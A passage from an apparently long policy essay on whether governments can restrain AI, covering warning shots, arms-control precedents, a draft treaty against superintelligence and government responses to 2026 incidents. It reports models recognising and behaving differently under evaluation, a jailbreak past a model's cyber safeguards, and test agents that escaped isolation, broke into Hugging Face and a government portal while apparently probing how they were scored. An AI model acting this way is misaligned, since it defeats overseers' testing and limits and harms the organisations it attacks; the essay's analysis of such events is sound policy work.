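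A shock can also lead governments to pursue a technology harder. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* gives the example of Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957. Within a year, Congress had put billions of dollars into education, and the United States was soon in a space race. An AI cyberattack that shut down a country's ports would alarm the public, but it would also show every military what such a system could do to an enemy. *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy* adds that a crisis may make possible extreme measures that have little to do with what happened.

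### Which AI harms would meet the conditions?

Suppose an AI agent run by an American company disables hospital computers in six countries in one night. The harm is sudden and crosses borders, and the company has records of what the agent did. This case is about as favourable to the warning-shot argument as any could be, but it still meets only some of the conditions. The company might blame a customer's instructions or an intruder, and outsiders would need its records to check. No international body has the standing on AI that the International Atomic Energy Agency had on nuclear accidents in 1986. The United States and China would also have to want an agreement more than they wanted an advantage. If they did agree on something, it would probably be a duty to report accidents, as after Chernobyl, which would be much easier to accept than a limit on development.

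Gradual harm is less likely to produce even that. If banks, newspapers and armies handed over more decisions to AI each year until few people could check them, there would be no single event to investigate, and every step would probably have saved somebody money. *On using crises to shift political will for AI* points out that several environmental laws followed harm that people could see where they lived, such as London's deadly smog of 1952 and a fire on a polluted river in Ohio. The ozone treaty is an exception, because governments acted before most people had felt any effect.

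Some people think concern can build without a disaster. *Warning shots* reports that worry about AI has spread over the past fifteen years, and very quickly since the start of 2026. The post also suggests job losses could create the will to stop AI. This is one person's experience, but it is a fair objection to the idea that politicians never act until people die. It doesn't show that a government would give up a military advantage because its voters were worried.

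The state responsible may also hide the harm. The Soviet Union concealed the cause of the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak for thirteen years, but it could not conceal Chernobyl because the wind carried fallout to Sweden. If an AI system went wrong on a secret military network, neighbouring states might have nothing to detect. The government that owned the system could still learn from the failure and withdraw it, but its rivals would not know about the failure and might deploy a system with the same fault.

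### Systems that behave well when tested

A government can act before an accident happens if tests reveal the danger first. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review produced with help from more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma". Officials who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The review also warns that testing before release has become less reliable, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A dangerous capability could therefore go undetected until after deployment.

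Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one random transcript of each kind, a model would rate the test as more test-like between 76 and 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The newest model from each of the three leading American developers in the study did better than that developer's older ones.

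A model that can spot a test when asked may not notice one in the middle of a task, or behave better because of it. The evidence on whether noticing a test changes behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that some researchers changed how often a model took covert actions by adding or removing its reasoning about being in a test, while others found that this had little effect on models' answers. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak link, in openly available models, between recognising a test and behaving differently in it.

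A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six fairly small models and found that their internal activity differed between tests and ordinary conversations. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a frontier model had harmful tendencies, because the model remarked on being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

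In the worked example, each state thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its system is dangerous, meaning it would cause a catastrophe if deployed. Each then runs a test that safe systems always pass. If the test catches 90 percent of dangerous systems, a pass reduces the risk to about 2.4 percent, and both states deploy. But if most dangerous systems recognise the test and behave well, so that it catches only 20 percent of them, a pass leaves a risk of about 16.7 percent. Two governments that still believed the test caught 90 percent would both deploy after a pass, thinking the chance of a catastrophe was about 5 percent when it was about 31 percent.

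Bad results are also open to doubt. Li and colleagues note that a model may misbehave in a simulation because it detects that its actions have no consequences. Tests are still worth running, but evaluation awareness gives ministers who want to deploy a system a reason to dismiss alarming results, and gives those who want to stop it a reason to dismiss good ones.

### If the first clear harm is irreversible

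Waiting for proof can't work if the proof is a catastrophe that nobody can undo. Asbestos had killed people for a century when Britain banned it, but there was still a population to protect. A permanent loss of control over AI would leave no chance for a later ban, so a government that took this possibility seriously would have to hold back based on a forecast. *Preparing for a warning shot* attributes a view of this kind to early writers on AI safety, especially Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who expected the evidence to arrive too late to use.

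The reply is that smaller failures usually come first. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that AI has developed more gradually than those writers assumed. Models are good at some tasks and poor at others, so a system that attempts something dangerous may well fail publicly. There have already been failures to learn from, including the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

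This reply is a strong answer to the claim that there will be no warning at all, but a weaker reason to wait. The systems that fail visibly are the less capable ones, and developers may correct the behaviour people noticed without removing its cause. A more capable system might then misbehave only when it could succeed. People can also get used to small failures. *The AI Safety community* describes the resulting problem for campaigners, who may lose credibility if they raise the alarm over every incident but act too late if they wait for a major one.

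Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that governments decide in advance what they will treat as unacceptable and which events will trigger emergency powers. Otherwise, officials have to interpret each failure while the technology's owners tell them it is under control. The first crash of the 737 MAX was a warning, but American regulators let the aircraft keep flying even though they had estimated the danger.

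## Does AI have the features that made past restraint possible?

Even if governments decided in advance which AI systems were unacceptable, they would still need a limit that their rivals could accept and that each side could check. Scholars have studied what makes such limits possible, mostly by comparing weapons that states agreed to restrict with those they refused to.

### What makes a limit likely to hold

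*Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (2015), by the law professor Sean Watts, considers how effective a weapon is, how new it is, how widely armies already use it, whether doctors can treat the wounds it causes, how far it upsets the existing order, and how notorious it is. States resist limits on effective weapons that are already in service. They are more willing to restrict a weapon that has a bad reputation or might weaken currently powerful states. Novelty can make a weapon easier or harder to restrict. In 1899 governments agreed not to drop bombs from balloons for five years, but they would not give up submarines, which were also new.

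*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth, 2022) separates whether states want a limit from whether they could keep it. Whether they want one depends on how horrible the weapon seems compared with how useful it is. A limit is easier to keep when it is clear, when states can check that others are respecting it, and when few countries need to agree. A complete ban on using gas is clear because any gas attack breaks it, whereas the submarine rules of 1930 were much less clear because they left a lot to each captain's judgement.

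Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspections must reveal enough to show that a state is complying with an arms agreement, but not so much that its enemies learn how to defeat it. Often no level of inspection does both. They find this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why the problem is worse for some dual-use technologies than for others. If inspectors can easily tell military uses from civilian ones, they don't need to see much. Battleships, for example, had no civilian use and were easy to see in a harbour. A laboratory growing bacteria is harder to judge because it might be making either vaccines or weapons. If armies and businesses use a technology everywhere, inspectors will come across many unrelated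 secrets while looking for violations. An agreement is least likely when the uses look alike and the technology is widespread.

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, add that there is no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute. This fits the American decisions to give up Project Pluto and biological weapons, both of which had substitutes. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a possible counterexample, because the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's missiles when neither had another way to stop one. But each could deter an attack by threatening to retaliate, which was a substitute for defence. The United States withdrew in 2002, saying that it needed protection from terrorists and rogue states.

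These scholars all knew how their cases had ended, and a weapon can look ineffective simply because states gave it up. Their lists are therefore more useful for comparing possible limits on AI than for predicting whether a particular limit will hold.

### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon can react faster than a person, and it can keep attacking when an enemy jams the radio link to its operator, so its military value rises as jamming improves. The idea of a machine choosing whom to kill horrifies many people, which should make a limit easier to agree on. Governments were discussing one in 2026. But dozens of countries and some armed groups can build armed drones from commercial parts.

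The line is also hard to check. Within hours, a software update can turn a drone that waits for its operator's command into one that chooses its own targets. An inspector would have to examine the code, and an enemy who understood the code could work out how to fool the drone.

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty avoided a similar problem. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, with nuclear or conventional warheads, so inspectors did not have to identify the warhead. Hatz describes Hickey's proposal, based on this treaty, to make restricted AI systems easier to tell apart from permitted ones. The closest equivalent would be to ban a whole class of armed drones, including those that people fly remotely. Armies that depend on such drones would probably refuse.

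### AI in nuclear command

AI could help with nuclear command in many ways, from sorting satellite data to ordering a launch. States would give up very little by agreeing not to let a machine order a launch. The machine would save a few minutes at most, and its mistake could destroy the country using it. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and their officers can already launch them without AI. The main exception is a government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack, because it might decide that automatic retaliation is worth the risk.

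Nobody could verify such a ban without learning a lot about a state's command system, including how to disable it. This is an extreme case of the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, but it may not matter much here. A government that thinks a machine with launch authority would endanger its own country will leave the decision to humans whatever its rival does, as in the 30 percent game. The United States and China endorsed the principle of human control in 2024 without inspections.

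The line is less clear when AI only gives advice. An officer with five minutes to decide and a recommendation on the screen may do little more than approve it.

### Training very capable general models

The same general model might both write a company's software and attack an enemy's computer network, so these models come close to the combination that Vaynman and Volpe consider hardest to control. With a limit on the scale of training, like the INF Treaty's ban on missiles of a certain range, inspectors would not have to work out what a model was for, but states would also lose the civilian benefits.

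The number of actors is more encouraging. The United States and China lead, and other countries would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML makes all of the most advanced machines for printing them. But China is developing its own supply chain, so these companies may become less important.

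Training also needs large numbers of chips, which are easier to find than software. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) judge how easily governments could find chip clusters of different sizes, measured in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. They propose banning training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which they calculate would take 16 H100s two years. The other times in the table assume that larger clusters work equally efficiently.

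| Number of H100s | How easy to find | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Hard to hide, because of the building and its power use | About 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Intelligence services could probably find them | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | Probably difficult | 4 months |
| 16 | Difficult, even for the government of the country they are in | 2 years |

A state could therefore break the limit in less than two weeks with 1,000 chips that its rivals might not find. But the limit is deliberately low, slightly below what developers used for models near the frontier in August 2025. A training run a hundred times larger than the limit would take the same chips more than three years.

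Better training methods will make smaller groups of chips more dangerous. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 16 chips two years to train would take the same chips 81 days with methods from two years later, and nine days with methods from four years later. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about as much computing power as two years of ordinary progress.

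A limit on training also does not restrict copies of models whose weights, the numbers set during training, are already public. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations each and had published the weights of many of them.

Inspecting data centres would expose some secrets, but how many depends on what inspectors need to know. Counting chips reveals fairly little, while examining training code and data could reveal trade secrets or military plans. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that counting explosives doesn't make them less useful, whereas a cyberweapon loses most of its value once an enemy knows about it. Slow cables between chips may help with part of this problem. They could let people use existing models while making it impractical to train new ones, because training currently requires much faster connections than running a finished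 model does.

| Feature that helps restraint | Autonomous weapons | AI that can order a nuclear launch | Training very capable general models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low military value | No: they can fight despite jamming | Mostly: it saves only minutes | No: they might decide a war |
| A ready substitute | Partly: remotely piloted weapons | Yes: human officers | No, if they would give a decisive lead |
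| Low economic value | Mostly, though they share parts with civilian products | Yes | No: many industries want them |
| Public horror | Yes | Yes | Partly: people fear them but like the products |
| A clear line | No: autonomy is a matter of degree | Yes for orders, no for advice | Yes, but computing power only roughly indicates danger |
| Inspection that protects secrets | No: inspectors would need the code | No: command systems are too sensitive | Partly: they could count chips without seeing code |
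| Few actors | No: dozens of states, and armed groups | Yes: nine states | Yes for now |
| Slow change | No: a software update can change the weapon | Mostly: people can keep the final decision | No: training gets cheaper every year |

A ban on AI that can order a nuclear launch looks more achievable than a ban on autonomous weapons or large-scale training, but states would give up so little that keeping it would be weak evidence of restraint elsewhere. A ban on autonomous weapons looks the least achievable. Large-scale training is easier to detect than most uses of software, but states might gain more from it than from any of the weapons they have given up. Maas, who is more hopeful than most about restraint, concedes that AI lacks several of the features that helped states hold back in the past.

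### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The 43 works that Hatz reviewed all draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. They often justify the comparison on the grounds that both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, and could cause harm on a global scale. They also recognise large differences. AI is software rather than a physical material, it changes faster, and private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from early on. No event has created the kind of agreement about the danger of AI that Hiroshima created about the bomb.

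Many proposals treat chips like uranium because both are physical, hard to make and necessary for the dangerous product. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarises, accept that the comparison has limits, because chips give off no radiation for inspectors to detect and nuclear technology has no close equivalent of published model weights. Baker is more optimistic and thinks that checking compliance with an AI treaty could be no harder than some of the nuclear inspections that have worked, if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods in advance.

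Hatz concludes that the comparison can be valuable even where the technologies differ, because it offers useful concepts, warns against past mistakes and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the concept of "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" from nuclear deterrence. Each power would threaten to sabotage the others' data centres to deter them from trying to dominate the world with superintelligence. This threat might serve the same purpose as the threat of retaliation that helped keep gas out of the fighting in Europe, but only if a state discovered a rival's project in time to sabotage it.

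This is a good defence of the comparison as a source of ideas, but a prediction of what states will do is only as reliable as the cases are similar. Hatz also left out works that did not engage closely with nuclear history or make recommendations, so her review may underrepresent people who think the comparison is useless.

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND report, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. The nuclear case is a partial success. In the 1960s President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten have ever built them. The internet succeeded with little control, as the American government funded the early research and then let private organisations set the standards.

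Genetic engineering is the best of the four examples of scientists restraining themselves. In the 1970s, scientists voluntarily stopped some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms because they feared creating microbes that cause cancer. About 140 people, including five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on rules under which the work could continue. Researchers in universities and industry all observed the pause, according to one of the accounts Vermeer cites. But they were briefly giving up certain experiments rather than a profitable product, and no government expected to lose a war because of the delay.

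The US attempt to restrict encryption is a cautionary precedent. When university researchers invented powerful new encryption methods in the 1970s, the US National Security Agency worried that it would no longer be able to read foreign messages. The government classified strong encryption products as munitions and restricted their export. But banks and online shops came to need strong encryption, American software companies lost sales, and the people officials most wanted to stop could still get it. The government removed most of the controls within a few years of a critical report in 1996. Some products kept the weak encryption designed for export, and researchers were still finding the resulting security flaws in 2023.

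Vermeer thinks different kinds of AI may need different treatment. Dangerous AI that requires a lot of money and equipment could be governed like nuclear technology, AI that poses little risk like the internet, and AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain like genetic engineering. However, a single model can move between these groups. The nuclear comparison is fairly good while a company is training the model in a huge data centre. Once the company publishes the weights, controlling the model is more like controlling encryption.

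### A draft treaty against superintelligence

Scher and colleagues published their draft agreement in November 2025. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and largely share his view of the danger.

The draft treaty tries to supply several of the features that AI lacks. Besides banning the largest training runs, it would require approval for any run above 10²² operations. Every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility open to inspectors. Owners would keep their chips, and people could keep using existing models, including published ones, so much of the economic value would remain. But nobody could retrain published models with more than 10²³ operations. The head of the treaty's technical body could change the limits immediately, for 30 days, to keep up with new methods.

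Scher and colleagues cite precedents for every article except Article II, which contains definitions. The last column of the table lists reasons to doubt these precedents.

| Article | What it would do | Main precedents | Weakness of the precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: purpose | Ban superintelligence everywhere | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty; blinding laser ban | Five states kept their nuclear weapons, and the lasers had modest value |
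| III: governing body | Give a council of the United States and China control | Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency | The board decides by majority, so no member can block it alone |
| IV: training | Limit the operations used | 1974 cap of 150 kilotons on underground nuclear tests; Washington Naval Treaty | Both let states keep powerful weapons |
| V: existing chips | Declare them and gather them within 120 days | Exchange of missile locations under the 1991 START treaty | Armies owned the missiles, but companies own most AI chips |
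| VI: new chips | Track them from the factory | Inspectors at missile factory gates under the INF Treaty | A chip is harder to identify from the outside |
| VII: use of chips | Put inspectors and cameras in data centres | More than 1,400 cameras used by the nuclear agency | Great powers have not accepted inspections that intrusive |
| VIII: research | Ban work that makes general AI more capable | American secrecy law of 1946; Asilomar | The Soviet Union still built a bomb, and much AI research is already public |
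| IX: researchers | Interview them and monitor their jobs | Programme that gave Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work | It relied mainly on offering jobs |
| X: information | Protect whistleblowers and inspect suspicious sites | Chemical Weapons Convention | In the convention's first 25 years, no member requested such an inspection |
| XI: disputes | Require an explanation within five days | Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten | Five days may be too long for AI |
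| XII: enforcement | Permit sabotage or military strikes as a last resort | 2010 cyberattack and 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear programme | Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate |
| XIII: testing | Test permitted models and adjust the limits | Sharing of missile test data under START | A missile can't recognise a test |
| XIV: revision | Hold a review every three years | Five-yearly reviews of nuclear and biological weapons treaties | AI can change a great deal in three years |
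| XV: withdrawal | Require a year's notice and the surrender of large groups of chips | Notice periods in other treaties | Scher and colleagues found no equivalent of the surrender |

The main objection is that most of these precedents come from agreements that let the great powers keep the weapons they valued most. Under the draft, the United States and China would give up a technology that either might expect to be decisive. Scher and colleagues answer that the precedents show such measures are workable, not that they will succeed. They accept that the political will does not yet exist, but think leaders who saw even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would want a treaty. This prediction, like a similar one by Yudkowsky and Soares, depends on leaders changing their beliefs.

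They also suggest building up to the full treaty in stages. The United States and China could begin with joint declarations and hotlines, then exchange confidential information about their data centres, and only later accept limits. This would test whether the two could trust each other before either gave up much. The drawback is that, in the meantime, the number of chips would keep growing and training would keep getting cheaper.

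The inspection rules are another weakness. The whole council would have to approve an inspection of a suspicious site, and since its only members at first would be the United States and China, either could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. The draft partly compensates for this by giving both countries all the information the technical body collects and letting them run their own intelligence operations. Refusing an inspection would also look suspicious. But if China refused, the United States would have to either accept the risk or confront a nuclear power.

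The ban on research may be even harder to accept. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that without such restrictions, a limit on computing power would become useless as methods improved. They estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the leading AI companies, few enough for governments to follow many of them. A few people working on an entirely different approach with ordinary computers might still escape notice.

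The draft also depends on Scher and colleagues' judgement in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable of doing much to advance AI research. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on training and worry less about how people used finished models. That judgement quickly became dated, as companies trained more capable models over the following year. Scher and colleagues warned that a later treaty would need more intrusive controls, and that checking how people used the chips might become impossible.

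### How would such an agreement end?

A government may hesitate to sign an agreement if it cannot tell when the limits will end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how earlier treaties handled this, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement on climate change. None of the treaties it surveys set out conditions for judging that the treaty had achieved its purpose and could end. They mostly dealt with countries that wanted to leave early.

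Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have agreed to limit the computing power used for training, and that nobody can switch off another country's chips. He compares possible conditions for raising the limit by asking whether they track the danger, whether states can check them, how much freedom they leave governments, and whether they have worked before. No condition does well on all four. A fixed expiry date is easy to check and has plenty of precedent, but companies could use the time to prepare to race once the limit expired. A lack of accidents would be easy to observe but would not prove that more powerful systems were safe, and someone who wanted the limit to stay could cause an accident to keep it in place. Progress in safety research would track the danger best, but experts disagree about how much progress would be enough.

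He therefore recommends imposing the limits first and deciding later how to relax them. Members would set up an organisation to propose the conditions within five years. If they could not agree on its proposals by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. The idea comes from the 1985 Vienna Convention, which committed countries to study the ozone layer before the Montreal Protocol required them to cut CFCs. Unlike the proposed agreement, the Vienna Convention imposed no binding cuts while the research was going on.

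The main objection is that the limits could expire while the danger remained. A government that wanted to race would only have to reject the proposed conditions and then refuse an extension. Scher and colleagues want an agreement of unlimited duration because five years may not be enough to make superintelligence safe. Finke replies that governments are more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little freedom. He assumes that the only real penalty for cheating is a damaged reputation, in which case a treaty that countries can leave legally may last longer than one they can escape only by violating it.

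The two proposals also differ on how quickly a country could leave. Finke recommends four months' notice, compared with a year in the draft treaty. He imagines that a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to catch up and starts building a data centre, which has taken as little as about four months. Members would need to be free to respond before the data centre was finished. But the same clause would let a member that wanted a head start begin large training runs four months after announcing its departure, with all its chips still in place. Finke would leave the clause out if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

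## What have governments done when AI systems caused or threatened harm?

No government has signed a treaty like those Scher and Finke propose. But since 2023, governments have at least six times ordered or asked a company to switch off or hold back an AI system. The United States did so twice in June 2026, weeks after Trump called off an executive order on AI because he feared it would slow American companies down.

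### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards that blocked requests related to cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was much better at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that use its models to defend their systems. NDTV Profit (2026) reports that the programme has about 200 members, including the US government.

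On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its AI models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The government's letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order was an export control, which the United States had previously applied to AI chips and equipment. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as apparently the first export control aimed at specific AI models.

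The order did not require a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so the company switched both models off for everyone worldwide. Its older models stayed available.

Early reports linked the order to a jailbreak (a way of getting around a model's safeguards) posted on X on 10 June, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. The company had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. It says government researchers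 tested the safeguards and agreed that these were extremely strong, but the government has not published its own account of the danger.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to around 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the export controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, ending what Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls an 18-day standoff. Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

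By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests. The company also committed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

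### Halting a risky product, or keeping a capability?

The episode can be read as an ordinary product safety case. Amazon found a fault, the government intervened, Anthropic fixed the fault, and the product went back on sale. The government acted within three days of the release, before anyone is known to have suffered harm, and at considerable cost to a leading American company. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, supported putting security first. "Some things are simply more important than revenue cycles, clickbait, and pre-IPO valuation," she wrote, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*.

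But the terms of the order look more like an attempt to keep a capability from others. The order would have let Americans keep using both models, even though an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. The more dangerous model, Mythos 5, returned before Fable 5 did, and at first only to American organisations. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick described the two weeks of talks as ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. Officials may also have feared that a group linked to China would use the jailbreak to reach Mythos's abilities, although The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* warns that this rests on anonymous sources.

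The government let foreigners use Fable 5 again after 18 days, which it would not have done if it had simply wanted to deny them a good model. The two readings are compatible if it wanted to deny them the ability to attack software. A jailbreak of Fable 5 threatened to give anyone that ability, and a better filter took it away. The government could then let the world use the filtered version while trusted organisations used the powerful one. But if Anthropic's tests were right, the order denied China nothing, because a Chinese model could already do what Amazon had made Fable 5 do.

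So the order is weak evidence that a state would give up a dangerous technology. American organisations did lose Mythos 5 for two weeks, but that was because Anthropic could not tell its users apart. Some European lawmakers saw the shutdown as proof that Washington held a "kill switch" over technology their countries relied on, and concluded that Europe needed its own AI. Restraining other states can therefore give them a reason to build the technology themselves.

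The case counts against the strongest sceptical claim, that a government in a race will never interrupt its own leading company. Sceptics can reply that the interruption was short. Several news outlets suggested that the government relented partly because foreign rivals might catch up while the model was frozen, but The Next Web calls this analysis, not an official explanation.

Hostility to Anthropic is another possible explanation, because the company was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. The government's treatment of OpenAI suggests that hostility was not the only reason. In late June, officials asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the United States had never asked an American company to restrict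 a model before its release. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June Reuters reported that it was delaying the full public launch.

The delay applied to American customers as well as foreign ones, so it was closer to restraint than the export controls were. It also came before the public had the model, when holding back is easier. OpenAI said GPT-5.6 had not reached its own critical level for hacking ability. Fortune (2026) reported that in tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the model found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one. OpenAI released the model on 9 July, about two weeks later. Sam Altman said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

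OpenAI linked the request to an executive order Trump signed on 2 June. The order set up a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Officials were still working out the details when they made the request. Both companies objected more to how the government had acted than to the idea that it might block a model. Anthropic said the government should have that power, but under a law with clear and fair procedures.

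### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, beginning two days after GPT-5.6 went on general release, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. This was considerably worse than anything in Amazon's report. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 joined the attack. They seem mostly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible.

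OpenAI's agents also breached an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and probed American government websites. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. The agents acted outside the limits their operators had set, and in July OpenAI took a week to realise it. The companies could still shut the agents down, so none of this was a permanent loss of control.

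OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so a government ban on deploying them would not have prevented the attack. A promise to build and test a system but not deploy it is a weaker safeguard when the system can reach the internet during testing.

### What governments did next

No government publicly ordered OpenAI to stop training or to withdraw a model because of these attacks. By contrast, the United States had acted within days over the Fable 5 jailbreak, which is not known to have hurt anyone. One reason may be legal, since export controls let the government restrict foreigners' access to a product overnight, but it had no equally quick and obvious tool for an accident inside an American laboratory. The difference also fits the view that officials worried mainly about who could use the technology, and less about what it might do by itself.

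The government action that followed was mostly investigation. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. At the end of that month, an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that this investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the attack can't have prompted it. Neither inquiry stopped a deployment.

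In June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI and Altman, arguing that the company knowingly released a product that encourages self-harm and violence. In September, Attorney General James Uthmeier asked a court for an emergency order that would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent safeguards and keep children off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026) reports that his filing cited incidents in which OpenAI's systems escaped their constraints, hacked into other companies' servers and got into government websites, sometimes without OpenAI's knowledge.

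The request for a Florida court to halt OpenAI's development goes further than any order governments have issued, though existing models could stay in use, according to The Blaze's *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk.'* (2026). The court might struggle to enforce such an order because OpenAI is based in California. No ruling had been reported by the end of November.

Other states had passed laws, mostly about transparency. California requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York has a similar law that takes effect in January 2027. Neither law had taken a model off the market. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* recounts that Trump had tried to discourage such laws with a December 2025 executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of fifty different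 state ones. His own party governs Florida, so the disagreement over restraint does not simply follow party lines.

The European Union has the clearest legal power to make a company withdraw a model. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, test a model, fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover and, if necessary, order the developer to restrict or recall the model. On 31 August the EU placed ChatGPT under stricter supervision as a large online service, its first such decision about a chatbot, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). That decision, made under an older law on online services, imposed new safety duties on OpenAI but left ChatGPT running.

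On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for safety. The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". It did not require any company to delay or withdraw a model.

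The companies did more to hold themselves back. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. In September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI announced a much wider pause affecting its most capable models. It also shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. The companies had commercial and legal reasons for these decisions, including the risk of lawsuits from anyone their agents attacked next.

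### What Washington and Beijing said about slowing down

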